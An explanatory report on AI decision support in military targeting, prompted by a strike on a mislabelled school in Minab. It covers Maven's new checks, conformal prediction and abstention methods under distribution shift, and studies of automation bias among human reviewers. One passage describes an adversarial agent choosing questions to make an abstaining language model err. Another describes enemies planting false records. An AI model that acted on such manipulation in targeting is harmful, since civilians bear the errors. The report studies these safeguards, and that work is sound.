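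The technical part of this claim is plausible. Today's language models can search the web in Persian, find a school's address and detect that it conflicts with a military label. The check would not have to be very accurate to save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and the software catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 510 targets, only nine of them correctly, and miss one civilian building. At half an hour each, people could examine the flagged targets in about 255 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the full list.

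But this would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result. A human analyst caught the change in 2019, and one of CNN's sources said that a surveillance tool had also detected the changes but that the findings did not reach the database. Commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts that did appear. An AI system that found the school but recorded it in another unlinked tool would have made no difference. Bloomberg's account also suggests that the AI-assisted system in use passed on the old label, so adding AI to a targeting system does not automatically add a check. This does not show that a dedicated check would have failed, since nobody has reported that Maven ran one on this site.

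It is also easier to find the school now that everyone knows it was there. A fair test would give the software thousands of old target records, without saying which ones were wrong, and count both the errors it found and its false alarms. The test would also need to include deception. No published account suggests that Iran converted the building to fool anyone, so Minab was a case of ordinary change, not adversarial adaptation. But if an army removed targets from its list because of public listings, an enemy could register a missile store as a clinic. It is therefore safer to have a person review each conflict between records, as the experts suggest, than to let the software remove targets by itself.

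### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

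The new check for inconsistencies could detect a conflict between an IRGC label and a school's public listing, and more recent reviews would prompt people to look at newer images. But the military has not published how many outdated records the new checks have found or missed, or how often they raise false alarms. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake. More flags will not help if hurried commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts.

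Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and that it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. This limit is sensible because software that could rewrite those records might spread its own mistakes, or an enemy's planted information, to every system that uses them. But it also means a person has to make each correction. If a Maven user learns that a building has become a school and nobody changes the database, the next planner who works from it will find the old label, as planners did after the analyst's note in 2019.

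## Tests of safeguards: change detection, abstention and human review

The new checks in Maven depend on software to detect a problem and on a person to act on it. Researchers have tested both parts, mostly in separate experiments and rarely on military tasks. Some of the software methods have mathematical guarantees, but these are narrower than they first appear.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

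Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. It works with any forecasting model because it uses only a record of the model's errors. If a model forecasts how long supply convoys will take, for example, conformal prediction turns each forecast into a range of travel times.

1. The planner collects 99 past trips that the model did not learn from and notes how many minutes each forecast was off.
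2. The planner sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 12 minutes.
3. If the model forecasts 60 minutes for the next trip, the planner gives a range of 48 to 72 minutes.

If the next trip is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a sorted list of all 100 errors. The error is at most 12 minutes in 90 of those places, so the range has a 90 percent chance of being right. In general, with n past errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the chance is ⌈n(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), where the brackets mean rounding up.

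This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the trips, old and new, was equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If an enemy starts mining the road, the next error will probably be among the largest, but the calculation will still produce a range labelled "90 percent" without any warning to the planner.

### Adjusting the range after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a setting αₜ that changes after every prediction:

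αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets how strongly the method reacts. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. The table shows four trips after the mining begins. For simplicity, the forecast is always 60 minutes and the planner keeps the same 99 past errors.

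| Trip | αₜ | Past error used | Range in minutes | Actual time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th (12 minutes) | 48 to 72 | 80 | Missed |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94th (15 minutes) | 45 to 75 | 85 | Missed |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99th (30 minutes) | 30 to 90 | 84 | Contained |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98th (26 minutes) | 34 to 86 | 82 | Contained |

If the third range had also missed, αₜ would have fallen below zero. The method would then have given an unlimited range for the next seven trips, which would always contain the true value but be useless for planning.

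One miss cancels nine successes, so αₜ can stay within bounds only if about one range in ten misses. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

This guarantee holds however the data change, even if an opponent chooses them, but it takes a long time to become useful. With a target miss rate of 10 percent and γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments, the formula gives 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be 28 percent. Getting within one percentage point takes about 18,100 predictions, or nearly 50 years of daily forecasts. A γ ten times as large cuts that to 1,900 predictions but makes the ranges swing more.

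The method did much better than this worst case on real share prices. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and highlighted four on which the fixed method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its 90 percent target on all 12. But Gibbs and Candès measured success over windows of 500 trading days. Fifty misses in a window would meet the target exactly, even if all 50 came in the worst weeks of a crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive method's guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over a stream of predictions. Like Hedge, the method needs to know each outcome.

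### Language models that decline to answer

A system answering a question in words can abstain instead of giving a range. It computes a confidence score for its answer and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The goal is usually to keep the error rate low on the questions it answers.

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) designed a method that learns the confidence threshold for answering from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. It treats 1,000 possible thresholds much as Hedge treats experts, penalizing wrong answers and abstentions. If the system answers with a confidence score of 0.8, every threshold below 0.8 would have led to the same answer, so one reaction gives information about roughly 800 thresholds.

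The abstention system was tested on GPT-5.4, with agreement among five sampled answers as the confidence score. In one test of 15,000 questions, another AI agent that could see the system's past decisions chose questions meant to cause mistakes. At first the agent asked only hard questions, and the system often abstained. The agent then mixed easy questions on which GPT-5.4 was underconfident with hard ones on which it was overconfident. The system still kept its error rate under the 20 percent target.

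Results were worse in a simpler test that mixed two sets of trivia questions, one harder than the other, with a target error rate of 10 percent. The overall error rate was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions were hard and 13.8 percent when four fifths were. The rate on the hard questions was about 16 to 21 percent throughout, so someone who asked only hard questions would have received up to about twice the target share of wrong answers, even when the overall rate was below the target.

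The formal guarantee is loose here too. For 30,000 questions, at 95 percent confidence, it allows an error rate about 7.5 percentage points above the target if the system answers every question, and about 14 points above it if the system answers half. In most of these tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 92 percent of a sample, so it disagreed with them nearly as often as the 10 percent target allows the system to be wrong.

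### Error budgets under four kinds of shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of change, using language models that choose from a list of options. The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the exact rates do not apply to leading models. The researchers set up the system on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories, and then changed the conditions.

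- **Domain shift:** the subject changed, for example to bank customers' messages with 77 possible categories.
- **Class-prior shift:** the news categories stayed the same but some became much rarer. This is a form of label shift.
- **Emerging classes:** half of the requests fitted none of the named categories, so the right choice was "none of the above".
- **Candidate-set shift:** the list of options was in a different order or wording, had a misleading extra option, or lacked the correct one.

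The SHIFT-JEV system estimates the chance that each answer is wrong, using signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. Saeed and colleagues used separate examples to choose a threshold for abstaining. They accepted a threshold only if they could be 90 percent confident that the error rate among answered questions was below a limit of 5, 10 or 20 percent. That assurance covers only conditions like those in the examples, so for new conditions they counted how often the system exceeded the limit. Each count covers nine changed environments and three training runs.

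| With a 10% error budget | 0.6-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in ordinary conditions | 51% | 93% |
| Answered after a shift | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong among answers after a shift | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests over budget | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The larger model's abstention rate rose from 7 to 40 percent when conditions changed. It rose most on the bank messages, where abstention was most needed because the untrained larger model's accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 91 percent on ordinary tasks. In a test of a continuing stream, the system answered none of these messages.

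A simpler rule that used only the probability of the top option went over budget in 15 of 27 tests with the smaller model and in 5 with the larger one. The more elaborate system was therefore a clear improvement only for the smaller model.

With a 5 percent error limit, the system answered none of the shifted questions using the smaller model and 1.4 percent using the larger one. In five of six runs, it also refused every ordinary question. The main reason was a shortage of examples, since a few hundred can support a 5 percent limit only if almost every answer is right. An army would want a much stricter limit for a decision to strike, and would have far fewer examples with known outcomes.

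When the correct option was missing from the list, every answer was wrong, but the system abstained only about 40 percent of the time on average. For the larger model, the rate ranged from 14 to 72 percent across training runs. A staff that asks a model to choose among three bad plans faces the same problem.

### Detecting that conditions have changed

SHIFT-JEV also monitors the stream of questions and answers for changes. The best alarms caught nearly all domain shifts and emerging classes within 2 to 13 questions. Alarms based on the model's confidence or on how the questions looked missed almost every class-prior shift, because each question looked normal by itself. A test that compared the frequency of each of the model's answers with its usual frequency caught 95 to 99 percent of these shifts after about 36 questions, but it also raised false alarms in 6 to 10 percent of unchanged streams.

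After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold, but this did not always make the answers safe. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the switch reduced the share of streams over the 10 percent budget from 98 to 44 percent for the smaller model. For the larger model, the share fell only from 100 to 84 percent, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

Further training can help a system adapt, and SHIFT-JEV keeps an update only if it clearly improves results on held-out questions. The system rejected every update in a control stage where nothing had changed. But it also rejected updates that improved the larger model's results on the test questions by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 held-out questions were too few to confirm the gain.

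None of the four changes was a concept shift like the one in Minab, and no alarm can reliably detect such a shift from questions and answers alone. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the alarms.

### One grave decision in a long record

A low average error rate can hide failures on the decisions that matter most. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 980 about transport and 20 about strikes. If it is wrong on all 20 strikes and 10 of the transport questions, its error rate is 3 percent, well within a 10 percent limit. An opponent could deliberately cause this pattern of errors.

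Separate error limits for strikes and transport would expose the problem, but each limit needs its own set of cases with known outcomes. Saeed and colleagues set separate thresholds after retraining, using 160 examples for each kind of task. The smaller model's error rate on ordinary tasks was then 11.6 percent, above the limit of 10 percent. For rare, serious decisions, abstention and alarms are therefore more useful as reasons to involve a person than as proof that the remaining answers are safe.

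### How people respond to wrong advice

People who review AI advice can rely on the system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject advice they should follow (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice affected people's decisions in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Overall, people changed their answer 23 percent of the time.

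The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with people's knowledge of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Calling the AI extensively tested raised the chance by only about 2 percentage points. These figures measure willingness to switch, which was often reasonable because participants had got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

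*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores.

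The cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but the army did not assign that training at random, and the public took the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion, because the cadets' trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Their total of 516 trials is close to the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524).

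Rejecting good advice can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Better models could therefore make reviewers less alert to the mistakes that remain.

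### Time pressure, effort and feedback

Evidence from medicine suggests that time pressure can make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across an important cut-off. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. They abandoned right answers about 7 percent of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Neither this aid nor the one in the aircraft experiments was a language model.

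The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. This suggests a simple improvement to the software, which is to make recommendations as easy to reject as to accept.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its accuracy after a few questions, provided they learned the right answer each time. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in practice, since people usually ask about things they do not know. Staff who approve targets, for example, seldom get such feedback.

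### When a person and a model do better together

Randomised trials with doctors give the best evidence about human-AI teams. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. None of the trials showed that doctors with AI clearly outperformed the AI alone.

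A model and a human reviewer together can make fewer mistakes than either would alone if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a person working alone would make 200. If the person corrects 30 of the model's mistakes and wrongly overturns 18 good recommendations, 88 mistakes remain. If the person wrongly overturns 45, the total is 115, which is more than if the organisation had followed the model every time.

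Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information the model lacks, as the analyst who had noticed the school in Minab did. How the software presents its answer also matters. According to research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can make people accept both right and wrong recommendations, while showing sources can help them reject wrong ones.

Little of this knowledge seems to have reached military users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, published in March 2026, found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users' judgment. An Anthropic official told the outlet that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Training reviewers would not fix every problem. Kahn and colleagues note that official procedures could require staff to trust a system too much, and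 senior commanders would then be at fault.

### CSET's recommendations and the evidence for them

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published advice by Probasco and colleagues for commanders who use AI decision support. The advice covers a system's scope, its data and how people work with it, and includes five recommendations. Neither CSET's summary nor the related paper reports a test of any of the recommendations, but other research is relevant to some of them.

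| Advice | Tested or argued for |
|---|---|
| Limit the scope: authorise a system for particular tasks, times and places, and withdraw it when conditions change | Argued for. SHIFT-JEV confirms that accuracy can collapse on unfamiliar tasks, but did not test rules for commanders |
| Check the data: ask whether they are relevant, skewed or too scarce | Argued for. Minab illustrates the danger but does not test the remedy |
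| Train and formally qualify operators | Partly tested. Cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the study did not isolate the effect of training |
| Recertify units regularly | Argued for. Saeed and colleagues tested only the recertification of software, with mixed results |
| Appoint an officer responsible for AI safety | Argued for |
| Record errors and harm | Argued for |

The advice on scope is especially relevant to language models because users can easily move from a tested task to an untested one in a conversational tool. Probasco and colleagues warn against an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, writes plans and sends orders to vehicles.

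The advice may still be good even though it is untested, and some of it would cost little. Armies also rely on many older methods without good evidence. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few military models of battles, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A simple, direct test of the training advice would assign operators at random to training now or in six months, then measure how often each group catches planted errors.

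### The cost in speed

Crews can probably review some options carefully and still save time, although commanders who bought these tools for speed may object to the review. In the Air Force's second DASH exercise, crews took about 16 minutes to write their own options. A crew that spent five minutes checking the tools' best few options would still have finished three times as fast, but checking 300 options for a minute each would take five hours.

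Delay can also be dangerous. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 percent of the relevant information, because waiting for more information often means deciding too late. A crew under missile attack may have no time for review at all. People can then exercise judgment only by setting rules for the system beforehand and checking what it did afterwards. The strike on Minab was not that urgent. Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should depend on the quality of the process and the risk.

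Staffing is a harder problem. If an organisation handles 1,000 decisions a day and its system abstains as often as the larger model in the SHIFT-JEV tests did, people must decide roughly 70 cases on an ordinary day and roughly 400 a day after conditions change. A review team sized for ordinary days could not keep up after such a change, so the organisation needs either reserve staff or permission to make fewer decisions.

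Research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* found that prompting people to think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance, but that people rate systems that do this less favourably. An organisation that chooses its tools by user satisfaction might therefore remove a useful check.
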